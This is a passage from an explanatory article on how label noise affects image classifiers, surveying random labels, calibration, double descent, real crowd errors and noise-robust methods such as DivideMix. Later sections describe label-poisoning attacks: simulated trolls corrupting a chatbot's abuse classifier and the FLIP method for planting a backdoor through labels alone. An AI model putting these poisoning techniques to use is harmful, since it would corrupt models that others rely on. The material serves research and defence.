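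Larger networks tended to do better. With 100 random labels per clean one on MNIST, a convolutional network reached 91% accuracy, while a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached about 40%. But this may not hold generally, as Arpit and colleagues found no relationship between network size and accuracy when they trained networks on random CIFAR-10 labels.

Rolnick and colleagues also biased the errors towards particular wrong classes, with 20 noisy labels per clean one. This did little extra harm until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the right one, as theory predicts. The content of the mislabelled pictures mattered more. When the added pictures came from CIFAR-100 and had random CIFAR-10 labels, accuracy fell only about half as much as when they came from CIFAR-10. Pictures of pure static had no noticeable effect, probably because nothing in the test set looks like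 static.

### Why both results can be true

Zhang and colleagues replaced correct labels, whereas Rolnick and colleagues added wrong ones. Replacing labels in CIFAR-10 until 82% were wrong, the rate in Rolnick's experiment, would leave only about 9,000 of the 50,000 labels correct. Rolnick's version had 550,000 training examples, about 100,000 of them correctly labelled.

Most of those extra examples were repeats of the same pictures. A CIFAR-10 picture appeared about 11 times on average, once with its correct label and otherwise with random ones. No network can fit contradictory labels for one picture, so it learns to predict the most common label, which is the true class. In Zhang's data each picture had a single fixed label, and a network could bring its loss close to zero by memorising those labels.

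Rolnick and colleagues checked whether the repetition mattered. They took 2,500 correctly labelled digits and added noise either by repeating those digits or by using other MNIST pictures, and the results were almost identical. But MNIST has only 57,500 other training pictures, so the check can't have gone beyond 23 random labels per clean one, and the repetition may have helped at 100 per clean one.

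A crowd project with a fixed budget and one label per picture is closer to Zhang's experiment, because each random click it pays for replaces a potentially good label. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that some networks can tolerate symmetric noise up to the theoretical limit, but only as the amount of data grows without bound.

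### Disagreement between training runs

A classifier can be inaccurate but still predictable. For example, one that calls every hairless cat a dog makes the same mistake every time. In *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn*, Bahri and Jiang (2021) measure unpredictability as "prediction churn", the share of test pictures for which two training runs on the same data produce different predictions.

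Two classifiers that each get 10% of the test pictures wrong may make exactly the same mistakes or disagree on as many as 20% of the pictures, so accuracy alone doesn't determine churn. Some churn is normal even without added label noise. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports substantial disagreement on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with their standard labels, including on pictures that a network classified correctly. An experiment on label noise therefore needs to measure churn with clean labels as well.

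*LiLAW* (2025) includes an experiment with randomly assigned labels, although it reports the spread of accuracy between runs instead of churn. The researchers further trained a pretrained classifier on a variant of CIFAR-100, five times for each condition. When they retrained the whole network on clean labels, its accuracy was 74.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. With 50% noise, accuracy fell to 46.3% and the standard deviation rose to 7.8 points.

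If one run is 50% accurate and another 40%, they must disagree on at least 10% of the test pictures. With a standard deviation of 7.8 points, two runs typically differ in accuracy by almost nine points, compared with just over one point for clean labels. So the noise raised the minimum churn about sevenfold. The actual churn could be much higher in both cases. Five runs also give only a rough estimate of the spread.

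The same experiment also shows that models with similar accuracy can differ in stability. When the researchers trained only the final layer, accuracy with 50% noise was 74.7%, almost the same as for the whole network with clean labels. But the standard deviation was only 0.14 points, compared with 1.1 points for the whole network, partly because the final-layer runs shared all their other weights.

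### Misplaced confidence

Random labels also distort the probabilities a classifier gives its answers. In Rolnick's MNIST experiment with 100 random labels per clean one, a network that had learned the label frequencies perfectly would give the right digit a probability of only about 11%. It would be under-confident, because it could still be right more than 90% of the time. A network that goes on to memorise its labels gives each of them a probability close to one, and it can then give equally high probabilities to wrong answers on new pictures.

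Experiments have found both under-confidence and over-confidence in networks trained with randomly assigned labels. *ProSelfLC* (2022) describes networks whose confidence was far below their accuracy before they began to fit wrong labels. The gap was larger with 40% symmetric noise than with 20%, and it was largest when memorisation began, after about 21,000 updates. *Dirichlet-Based Prediction Calibration for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) reports that DivideMix, a training method designed for noisy labels, was often over-confident on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise.

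The clearest recent figures come from *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), which tested a model that doesn't classify images. The model's average confidence was 6.6 percentage points above its accuracy with clean labels, but 4.6 points below with 10% symmetric noise, 12.3 points below with 20% and 24.3 points below with 40%. The researchers ran each noise level once. They also adjusted the model's confidence using data that contained wrong labels, so they couldn't tell how much of the gap came from the training itself.

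The usual measure, expected calibration error, did not capture part of this change. It groups predictions by confidence and averages the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, regardless of direction. At 10% noise the error was 6.4%, close to the 7.0% for clean labels, even though the model had switched from over-confidence to under-confidence.

Developers who have only noisy labels can still measure confidence properly if they know the noise rate. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that they need an estimate of the average noise within each confidence group, and don't have to find out which labels are wrong. For symmetric noise, we can turn the earlier formula round to recover the true accuracy $A$ from the measured accuracy $\tilde{A}$:

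$$A = \frac{\tilde{A} - \tau/(c-1)}{1 - \tau - \tau/(c-1)}$$

With ten classes and 40% noise, a group that scores 54.4% on the noisy labels is about 90% accurate on the true labels. If its average confidence is 60%, the noisy score makes the classifier look over-confident when it is badly under-confident.

### When larger networks or longer training make things worse

Label noise can also make it hard to predict the effect of changing the training setup. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet18 networks that differed only in layer width on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They gave between 0% and 20% of the pictures a random wrong label and trained each network for 4,000 passes through the data.

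As the networks got wider, test error fell, rose, then fell again, a pattern called "double descent". Test error peaked when a network was just large enough to fit all its training labels. On CIFAR-10 without added label noise, the curve only flattened at that point, but adding noise produced a peak. More noise also moved the peak towards larger networks, because wrong labels are harder to fit.

Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that a network at the peak has essentially one way to fit all the labels, and that forcing it to fit the wrong ones ruins its other predictions. A much larger network has many ways to fit them, and training tends to find one that does little damage to other predictions. The researchers offer this explanation as an unproven intuition. They also found that combining several networks helped a lot near the peak, which suggests that networks of that size make different mistakes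 from one another.

Training time had a similar effect. With 20% label noise, the test error of a large network fell, rose and fell again during training. For a medium-sized network it fell and then rose, so stopping early was best, and for a small one it kept falling. A developer who watched only part of the large network's run could misjudge whether to continue.

More data didn't always help small convolutional networks trained on noisy CIFAR-10 labels either. Within a range of network sizes, training on four times as many pictures gave no improvement. Outside that range, extra data reduced the error as usual.

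The curves follow a regular pattern, which a researcher can see after training enough networks. Double descent does not require label noise. CIFAR-100 produced a peak with its original labels, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) demonstrates double descent in a linear model. However, *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) found that double descent over training time appeared only when label noise exceeded a critical level.

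Developers may rarely see the peak in practice, because early stopping usually removes it. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) gives this as a possible reason why studies of ever-larger vision transformers, a newer type of image network, generally don't show double descent. According to *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, test error also rises again for the widest networks if there is enough label noise relative to the size of the dataset, so a medium width works best.

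### Pretrained models

The experiments of 2016 to 2019 mostly trained networks from scratch. Developers can now start from a model already trained on a large collection of pictures and either retrain all of it or train only a new final layer (linear probing). The choice makes a large difference when labels are random. In the *LiLAW* experiment, 50% noise reduced accuracy by 28.6 percentage points with full retraining, but by only 6.3 points with linear probing.

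This comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of linear probing. The researchers included the fully retrained network only as a diagnostic baseline, and it was already six points behind with clean labels, so its training settings may have been poor. Early stopping or a lower learning rate might have prevented some of the accuracy loss.

The direction of the effect is still plausible, because a final layer has few weights and receives a fixed description of each picture. If a mislabelled cat has nearly the same description as hundreds of correctly labelled cats, the layer can't easily memorise it without getting the others wrong, so it tends towards the most common label, as in Rolnick's experiments. A fully retrained network can change the descriptions and memorise the wrong labels, as Zhang's networks did. But researchers disagree about where memorisation happens. *What is the role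 of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) cites evidence for the last layers, for neurons scattered throughout the network, and for the layers that produce the descriptions.

A frozen model should protect much less against a group that has agreed on its answers, because similar descriptions then help the final layer learn the false rule.

A model's size and design also affect how well it tolerates noisy labels. In *Balancing Accuracy, Calibration, and Efficiency in Active Learning with Vision Transformers*, Mots'oehli, Mogale and Baek (2025) took pretrained vision transformers and trained them further on small numbers of noisy labels. Larger versions of the standard design, ViT, were consistently more accurate and had better-calibrated confidence than smaller ones, even with moderate to high noise. Swin, another type of vision transformer, was less robust than ViT at every noise level.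 The larger ViTs did not show the drop in accuracy that double descent would predict at some intermediate size, possibly because they had already learned from other images, unlike Nakkiran's networks.

Image-text models such as CLIP, which learn to match pictures with captions, can be adapted through an even lighter form of training called prompt learning. As *TecoPrompt* (2026) describes it, developers freeze the model and adjust only a small set of numbers that act like extra words in each class's description. This should limit the model's ability to memorise individual pictures.

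## Experiments with the mistakes of real annotators

Unlike random label errors, people's mistakes are not equally likely on sharp and blurred pictures, so researchers have also trained classifiers on labels that real workers got wrong.

### Relabelling CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Jiaheng Wei and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers to relabel the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10. Workers saw ten pictures at a time, chose one of the ten classes for each, and earned three cents if they finished within two minutes. Three different people labelled each picture, and 747 people took part. The researchers blocked workers who answered in a fixed pattern, such as giving every picture the same class, but they used no gold questions and rejected nobody for inaccuracy.

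The result, CIFAR-10N, contains five sets of labels made from the same answers.

| Label set | Label used for each picture | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random 1, 2 and 3 | One worker's answer | 17.2%, 18.1% and 17.6% |
| Aggregate | The majority answer, or a random one if all three differ | 9.0% |
| Worst | A wrong answer, if any of the three workers gave one | 40.2% |

The "Worst" set is a deliberately hard test because it uses a wrong answer whenever one is available, which no real project would do. The "Aggregate" set is more realistic, although it uses a plain majority vote, without a Dawid-Skene model to give careless workers less weight.

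The majority vote left 9% of the labels wrong, compared with about 6% if the workers had erred independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong classes. The published rates also imply that all three workers chose the same "wrong" label for about 240 pictures, compared with three or four if their errors had been independent. The workers may have been right about some of these pictures, because Northcutt and colleagues found errors in about 0.5% of CIFAR-10's original test labels.

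Some of the wrong labels probably came from workers who weren't trying. The researchers had split the pictures into ten batches at random, but individual answers were wrong 25% of the time in the third batch and 13% in the fifth. Because the split was random, nearly all of the difference must come from the workers, and Wei and colleagues suspect that more workers submitted low-quality answers in the third batch. Voting removed most of these extra errors, leaving 10.8% of the labels wrong in the third batch and 7.1% in the fifth. This fits random clicking better than collusion, since colluders' errors would have survived the vote.

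CIFAR-100N has one worker's answer per picture. Workers first picked one of 20 groups, such as "fish" or "trees", and then a class within it. Their class differed from the official label for 40.2% of the pictures. Some of these answers are reasonable, as when a worker chose "man" for a picture of a man holding a flatfish. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was a wrong one, so a classifier that learned the most common label would misclassify typical pictures of them.

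### Human errors and synthetic copies of them

Wei and colleagues then made a synthetic copy of each label set with the same transition matrix. If workers had labelled a certain share of trucks "automobile", the copy gave that label to the same share of trucks, chosen at random. They trained a ResNet-34 on each version.

| Training labels | Noise rate | Test accuracy, human errors | Test accuracy, synthetic copy |
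|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original labels | about 0% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10N, Aggregate | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10N, Random 1 | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10N, Worst | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-100, original labels | about 0% | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| CIFAR-100N | 40.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the human errors did much more harm than their synthetic copy. At a noise rate of 9%, the human errors lowered accuracy by about five percentage points, and the synthetic copy lowered it by less than one.

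The difference comes from which pictures people mislabel. Wei and colleagues sorted the pictures in each class into five groups of similar pictures and counted the labels in each group. Synthetic errors were about equally common in every group, while human errors were concentrated in some of them. If people mislabel many similar trucks as automobiles, the network can learn the mistake as a rule and apply it to new pictures.

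Networks also memorised pictures more readily when they trained on the human labels. Wei and colleagues counted a picture as memorised once the network gave any class a probability above 95%. This measure can't distinguish between fitting one odd picture and confidently learning a false rule about many similar ones. We have used "memorisation" to mean only the first, but the false rule would do more damage to test accuracy.

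Stopping training early would probably not have closed the gap, because *ε-Softmax* (2025) lists the same accuracies for standard training on human labels and reports them as the best reached at any point in training.

On CIFAR-100, the gap was only 1.2 points, about the same as the variation between runs, possibly because the human errors there were more like the synthetic ones. In about half of the 100 classes, the researchers found no significant evidence that the chance of an error depended on the image.

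Human errors aren't worse by every measure. Paleka and Sanyal found that networks trained on these human labels were less vulnerable to small image changes than networks trained on symmetric noise. *LARP* (2025), which studied how to filter a dataset before anyone knows which models will train on it, reports similar results for the "Random 1" labels and for uniform synthetic noise.

### Wrong pictures from web search

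Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, seem to have found the opposite, that realistic errors do less harm than synthetic ones. They collected pictures from Google Image Search and asked three to five workers whether each picture matched the class name it got from the search. They then replaced up to 80% of the pictures in two datasets, Mini-ImageNet (100 of ImageNet's classes) and Stanford Cars (196 models of car), with web pictures that the workers had rejected. For example, a picture of a fly from a search for "ladybug" would replace a picture of a real ladybug and carry the label "ladybug". For comparison, they made versions with symmetric noise, which kept the original pictures and changed their labels.

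The table shows test accuracy with 40% noise. "Best" is the highest accuracy during training, and "final" is the accuracy at the end.

| Dataset and starting point | Symmetric noise: best | Symmetric noise: final | Web errors: best | Web errors: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, from scratch | 56.9% | 43.5% | 64.5% | 54.7% |
| Mini-ImageNet, pretrained | 81.6% | 61.0% | 80.7% | 74.0% |
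| Stanford Cars, from scratch | 40.4% | 37.2% | 77.4% | 76.9% |
| Stanford Cars, pretrained | 69.3% | 56.8% | 82.2% | 81.4% |

Web errors did less harm in every comparison except the best accuracy of the pretrained network on Mini-ImageNet. That network had an unusual advantage because it had already trained on the same classes in ImageNet, with mostly correct labels.

With web errors, accuracy also fell less after its peak. Jiang and colleagues suggest from this that networks may not learn general patterns before they memorise web errors, and warn that early stopping may help less. But the fall measures how much damage later training does, not the order in which the network learns. Memorising a fly as a "ladybug" may do little harm to predictions for the test pictures.

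### Why the two results differ

Jiang and colleagues compared realistic errors with symmetric synthetic noise, while Wei and colleagues compared them with synthetic noise that copied the confusions people had actually made. But both teams placed the synthetic errors on random pictures, so the difference in noise can't be the whole explanation.

The content of the mislabelled pictures probably matters more. Every picture in CIFAR-10N belongs to one of the ten classes, and the test set contains 1,000 pictures of each. A network that learns to label some trucks as automobiles therefore loses accuracy on trucks in the test set. The rejected web pictures mostly belonged to none of the dataset's classes. A network that learns to label flies as ladybugs loses little test accuracy, because the test set has no flies. The mistake could still matter to someone who used the classifier on garden photographs.

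Rolnick's experiments support this explanation, since random labels did only about half as much harm when the added pictures came from outside the test classes. Jiang and colleagues suggest another reason, that wrong web pictures resemble the right ones. The network may still learn something about ladybugs from a fly on a leaf labelled "ladybug", but it learns nothing useful from a bus with that label. Both explanations could be right, and neither team tested them separately.

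The training setup changes the size of the effect but doesn't explain the reversal. Wei and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, and when Jiang and colleagues did the same, web errors still did less harm than symmetric noise. Mixing web pictures with the original ones doesn't explain the reversal either, because accuracy still varied much less with the noise rate when Jiang and colleagues built the whole training set from web pictures.

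The likely harm from crowd labels therefore depends on the workers' task. Workers who check search results, as ImageNet's did, can let through wrong web pictures. If workers choose among all the classes, their mistakes are more like those in CIFAR-10N. The distinction is less clear when a dataset has many classes, because a picture that a search returns by mistake is more likely to belong to another class in the dataset, as with the digital watches labelled "stopwatch".

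### When disagreement is useful

A wrong answer can also contain information about the picture. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 answers for CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures, about 51 for each, and called the result CIFAR-10H. They trained networks on the share of people who gave each answer instead of only the most common one.

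Suppose 70% of people call a blurred picture a cat and 30% call it a dog, while a classifier gives cat 70%, dog 20% and truck 10%. Training on the single label "cat" would give a push of +0.3 on cat and −0.2 on dog. Training on the human shares instead gives no push on cat, +0.1 on dog and −0.1 on truck, so the classifier learns to treat dog, but not truck, as a reasonable second guess.

The researchers trained eight kinds of network on these pictures and tested them on others. Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and from 49.4% to 51.4% on less familiar examples, such as zebras in place of horses. The probabilities improved more, with cross-entropy falling by 29% on the ordinary pictures and 38% on the less familiar ones. The networks became much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

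The benefit depended partly on keeping each picture's own spread of answers. For comparison, Peterson and colleagues gave every picture in a class the same average spread. For the VGG network, cross-entropy against people's answers to new pictures (lower is better) was 0.42 with the class average and 0.34 with each picture's own spread. Single labels drawn from the human answers did almost as well, at 0.35. A minority answer can therefore be useful even as a picture's only label, provided that people choose it about as often as the picture warrants.

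Disagreement between annotators is informative only if they are looking at the pictures. Random clicks add no useful information, and colluding annotators can make a false answer look like a natural second choice. For CIFAR-10H, Peterson and colleagues paid 7.5 cents for ten pictures, set no time limit, and removed 14 people who failed checks on obvious pictures. According to Wei and colleagues, about 5% of the individual answers in CIFAR-10H are wrong, compared with about 18% in CIFAR-10N.

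### Co-teaching

A project with only one doubtful label per picture can't measure disagreement between annotators, but it can change how the network trains. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) relies on the tendency of networks to fit correct labels first, so a picture with a high loss early in training is more likely to have a wrong label.

Co-teaching trains two networks that start from different random weights. From every batch of pictures, each network selects the examples on which its own loss is lowest, and the other network trains on them. A single network that selected its own examples could keep reinforcing its early mistakes, whereas two networks make somewhat different mistakes, so each can filter out some of the other's.

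At first the networks use every example, and then they gradually discard more. In the experiments, the share they kept on pass $T$ through the data was

$$R(T) = 1 - \tau \min\left(\frac{T}{10},\, 1\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the noise rate. If 40% of the labels are wrong, the networks discard 20% of the examples on the fifth pass and 40% from the tenth pass onwards. The developer therefore needs at least an estimate of the noise rate. On MNIST with 45% pair noise, Co-teaching raised accuracy from 56.5% to 87.6%.

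### DivideMix

Co-teaching doesn't train on the examples it discards, even though the pictures themselves are fine. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) discards only the suspect labels and still trains on the pictures.

DivideMix also trains two networks. After a short period of ordinary training, it fits two bell curves to the losses, one for low-loss examples and one for high-loss examples. This gives each label a probability $w$ of being correct. If $w$ is below a threshold, usually 0.5, DivideMix removes the label. Each network then trains on the other network's division of the data.

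For a picture that keeps its label, the software blends the label $y$ with the network's own prediction $p$:

$$\bar{y} = w\,y + (1-w)\,p$$

Suppose someone has labelled a picture "dog", the label's weight $w$ is 0.6, and the network predicts 80% cat and 20% dog. The blended target is 68% dog and 32% cat, and the next step increases the larger share. For a picture without a label, the software averages both networks' predictions over several altered copies and uses the average as the target. It also blends pairs of pictures and their targets, which makes individual examples harder to memorise.

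Errors that favour particular classes make it harder to separate mislabelled examples from correctly labelled ones. Li and colleagues found that the networks quickly fitted such errors during the initial training, so wrong labels no longer had noticeably higher losses. They added a penalty for overconfident predictions, which helped on CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise. The method still depends on wrong labels being harder to fit than correct ones, and malicious labellers can exploit this.

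Wei and colleagues tested both methods on the human labels.

| Training labels | Standard training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original labels | 92.9% | 93.4% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-10N, Aggregate | 87.8% | 91.2% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10N, Random 1 | 85.0% | 90.3% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-10N, Worst | 77.7% | 83.8% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-100, original labels | 76.7% | 73.5% | 76.9% |
| CIFAR-100N | 55.5% | 60.4% | 71.1% |

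DivideMix lost almost no accuracy to ordinary human errors on CIFAR-10, and about three points on the "Worst" labels. Part of its lead over standard training comes from its more elaborate training procedure, since it was also more accurate with the original labels. Co-teaching and DivideMix both nearly removed the difference in accuracy between training with human errors and training with synthetic ones. On the "Worst" labels, that difference was 9.0 points with standard training, 1.9 with Co-teaching and 1.0 with DivideMix.

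### Recent methods and pretrained models

A method that works well on synthetic noise may help much less with real errors. MentorMix, a method developed by Jiang and colleagues, raised the best accuracy on Mini-ImageNet by 16.3 points with 50% symmetric noise but only 2.4 points with 50% web errors. *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (2026) reports a similar problem on Animal-10N, a set of animal pictures with about 8% real label errors. Its own method reached 84.3%, the best result in its comparison, while several methods that had done well on synthetic noise did worse.

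CIFAR-N is still a common test. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) uses it alongside three kinds of synthetic noise. But results on CIFAR-10N aren't always comparable, because papers use different sets of its labels. *Step-E* (2025) uses the "Aggregate" labels, which have a 9% noise rate, while *Drainage* (2025) uses the "Worst" labels, which have a 40% noise rate.

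Newer methods don't always beat older ones. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) reports 62.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100N, ahead of the eight methods in its comparison but well below the 71.1% that Wei and colleagues reported for DivideMix. The newer method changes the training objective, while DivideMix needs two networks and a more elaborate procedure. Newer datasets such as *dopanim* (2024), which provides several people's noisy labels for animals that look alike, allow other comparisons.

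Starting from a good pretrained model also helps. Jiang and colleagues compared seven pretrained networks and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better after further training on web errors, with correlations of 0.91 on Mini-ImageNet and 0.88 on Stanford Cars. They found no such relationship when they trained the same designs from scratch.

Developers can combine pretrained image-text models with methods for noisy labels. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) trained a single layer on CLIP's fixed image features and found that a technique for recognising correctly labelled but difficult examples still improved existing methods for selecting training examples.

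*Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead changes the loss in prompt learning. It applies softmax twice, so a label that contradicts a confident prediction has almost no effect on the scores. In comparisons with symmetric and pair noise, the method was much more accurate than CoOp, a standard form of prompt learning, especially at high noise rates. Human errors could be harder to suppress, because a picture that misleads workers may also mislead the pretrained model.

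## Experiments with deliberately false labels

Unlike random clickers and honest workers, an attacker may choose which labels to falsify. Researchers first studied such attacks on classifiers much simpler than neural networks. *BadLabel* (2023) traces the idea to a 2010 attack that labelled ordinary emails as spam. In 2011 Biggio, Nelson and Laskov devised false labels to mislead a support vector machine, which separates two classes with a boundary that depends on only some of the training examples. A few well-chosen flips can therefore move the boundary further than the same number of random ones. In 2012 another team searched for the flips that most increased the classifier's loss, and reduced its accuracy further.

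According to *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Biggio and colleagues also proposed a defence that makes the boundary depend on more of the examples. It assumes that every label has the same independent chance of being flipped. This assumption fits random clicking better than an attack.

### One flooder or several malicious labellers

Dawson and Polikar tested modern training methods against labellers who lie. They simulated each labeller with a small neural network trained on its own sample of pictures, so that different labellers made different mistakes. An honest labeller gave the class its network rated most probable, and a malicious one gave the second most probable. For example, if a network gave "7" a probability of 70% and "9" a probability of 20%, an honest labeller would answer "7" and a malicious one "9". Only one labeller labelled each picture.

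The experiments used MNIST and SVHN, a set of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers.

| | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated labellers | 10 | 5 |
| Error rate of honest labellers | about 7.6% | about 9% |
| Flooding: honest labels in total | 9,000 | 80,000 |
| Flooding: labels from the one malicious labeller | 0 to 49,000 | 0 to 424,000 |
| Several adversaries: labels from each labeller | 5,800 | 100,000 |
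| Several adversaries: number of malicious labellers | 0 to 9 | 0 to 4 |

In the largest flooding attacks, one labeller supplied about 84% of all the labels. These attacks left the number of honest labels unchanged, as in Rolnick's experiments with random labels. In the other attack, each malicious labeller replaced an honest one, so adding false labels reduced the number of honest ones.

Dawson and Polikar compared their method with DivideMix, SEAL and PLC. SEAL retrains a network on the average of its own earlier predictions, and PLC gradually changes labels that conflict with the network's confident predictions. All three lost accuracy as the malicious share grew and eventually failed under both attacks. Dawson and Polikar's method stayed accurate through the largest floods. Against several malicious labellers, it tolerated a larger malicious share than the others, but it also failed when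 nearly all the labellers were malicious.

These results are more useful for showing which methods fail than for predicting a particular project's accuracy. Dawson and Polikar plotted the trends and warned against reading them as benchmark scores. They mostly kept each method's recommended settings, because a project under attack would have no correctly labelled pictures to tune them on.

The three methods probably failed because they use a network's own predictions or losses to decide which labels to distrust. This works while most labels on similar pictures are right. On MNIST, the nine honest labellers supplied about 8,300 correct labels, and the largest set of false labels was almost six times that size. When false labels outnumber correct ones on similar pictures, the network learns the false labels first, and its predictions and losses then make the honest labels look like mistakes.

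According to Dawson and Polikar, this happens because pooling the labels removes the information about who gave them. A network trained on the pooled labels learns a mixture of all the annotators' habits, including those of the annotator who deliberately gives false labels.

### Keeping the labellers apart

Dawson and Polikar's method trains a separate network to imitate each labeller. Each network learns from its labeller's answers and from the other labellers' pictures, with the labels removed. Every network then labels the whole dataset, so each MNIST picture gets ten labels even though only one labeller saw it. An aggregation method combines these labels, and DivideMix trains the final classifier on the result. Without DivideMix, the method still withstood malicious labels, but honest labellers' mistakes harmed its performance.

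Flooding fails against this method because supplying more labels doesn't give a labeller more influence. A labeller who supplied 49,000 labels contributes one opinion in ten on each picture, the same as a labeller who supplied 1,000. But each additional malicious labeller adds another opinion, so the method can't protect a project in which most labellers lie. An attacker could presumably exploit this by splitting a flood of labels among many accounts.

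The project also has to record who gave each label and collect enough labels from each person to imitate them. Training one network per labeller is easy with ten labellers, but ImageNet had tens of thousands. Dawson and Polikar acknowledge how much computing this takes. They also couldn't run the experiment on CIFAR-10, because training believable labellers would have used up too many of its pictures. Their evidence therefore comes from pictures of digits labelled by networks instead of people.

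### Simulated trolls in a text study

Knowing who gave each answer also helped with text, in a study of chatbots that learn from the public (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*). The researchers used 200 examples to train a classifier to recognise abusive messages. Each user contributed about ten messages, each labelled "safe" or "unsafe". Half of the users were honest and half were simulated trolls. The messages came from crowd workers and had known labels, so the researchers could falsify the labels in a controlled way.

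The table gives the classifier's error rate on new messages. With honest users only, it was 4%.

| Troll type | Behaviour | Standard training | Judging single answers | Judging users and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary troll | Flips 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 12% |
| Master troll | Does the same with messages that are hard to classify | 29% | 18% | 11% |
| Safe troll | Labels everything "safe" | 21% | 20% | 10% |
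| Unsafe troll | Labels everything "unsafe" | 22% | 21% | 10% |
| Lazy troll | Gives random labels 80% of the time | 16% | 8% | 8% |
| Gaslight troll | Submits only disguised abuse and labels it "safe" | 21% | 31% | 28% |

Lazy trolls, who click partly at random, did about half as much damage as ordinary trolls. Half of their random answers were right by chance, so they made about 20% of all labels wrong, compared with about 40% for ordinary trolls.

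Ju and colleagues judged individual answers by splitting the data into parts and predicting the labels in each part with a classifier trained on the others. They discarded any answer that disagreed with the prediction. For the last column, they first removed every user whose answers disagreed too often, then filtered the remaining users' answers individually.

Judging users rather than single labels helps because one disagreement with the classifier is weak evidence of trolling. The classifier may be wrong, or an honest user may have made a mistake. Suppose the classifier disagrees with 20% of an honest user's labels and 70% of a troll's. Discarding every label it disagrees with would lose 20% of the honest user's labels and keep 30% of the troll's. Removing every user with at least five disagreements in ten labels would remove only about 3% of honest users and about 95% of trolls.

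Removing whole users worked less well on its own, leaving an error rate of 23% against ordinary trolls, compared with 19% for judging single answers. Ju and colleagues consider it too severe, because even a troll who flips 80% of labels gets the rest right, and this classifier had few examples to learn from. Combining the two methods could catch persistent trolls without a threshold so strict that it discarded useful data.

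No method beat standard training against gaslight trolls, and most increased the error. The training data contained no correctly labelled examples of disguised abuse, so a classifier could not learn that the trolls' labels were false. An image project would have the same problem if a group labelled every hairless cat "dog" and honest workers labelled none of them.

Ju and colleagues also ran a test on 527 real messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot. They found more of the abusive or unhelpful messages when they scored each message together with the same person's other messages than when they scored it alone. These people had not labelled anything, so the test did not involve false labels.

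### Planting a backdoor with labels alone

The malicious labellers described so far made classifiers less accurate in general. A more careful attacker can plant a backdoor while leaving accuracy nearly intact. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, did this without altering any training pictures. In their main example, the classifier mistakes a truck for a deer if the picture contains a trigger, a pattern of faint stripes that changes each pixel's brightness by at most 6 levels out of 255.

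The FLIP attack has three steps. The attacker first trains a private network with an ordinary backdoor, by adding striped trucks labelled "deer" to the data, and saves the network's weights at many points during training.

The attacker then looks for labels that would push another network in the same direction using only the untouched pictures. Starting from saved weights $\theta_k$, one training update on the tampered data gives weights $\theta_{k+1}$. An update on the original pictures, with adjustable labels, gives $\phi_{k+1}$. The attacker adjusts the labels to reduce

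$$L = \frac{\lVert \theta_{k+1} - \phi_{k+1} \rVert^2}{\lVert \theta_{k+1} - \theta_k \rVert^2}$$

If $L$ were zero, the false labels would have changed the network exactly as the striped trucks did. This is possible in principle because every picture affects the same weights, so many small changes from ordinary pictures can add up to the change that the tampered pictures would have caused.

The labels at this stage are mixtures such as "60% truck, 40% deer", but a crowd worker has to choose one class. In the last step, the attacker finds the pictures where a wrong class's share most exceeds the right class's share, labels them as that wrong class, and leaves all other labels unchanged.

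Jha and colleagues compared FLIP with a cruder attack that labelled randomly chosen trucks "deer". The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-32, which was 92.4% accurate when trained on the original labels.

| Labels changed | FLIP: clean accuracy | FLIP: attack success | Random trucks: clean accuracy | Random trucks: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (1%) | 91.7% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 7.7% |
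| 1,000 (2%) | 90.7% | 99.4% | 91.0% | 16.2% |
| 1,500 (3%) | 89.9% | 99.8% | 90.0% | 23.0% |

Dey and Islam (2026) independently repeated the main result in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*. They trained networks on the published FLIP labels and measured an attack success rate of 99.7% with 3% of labels changed. Clean accuracy fell from 92.6% to 89.5%.

### Why a prank at the same rate does less

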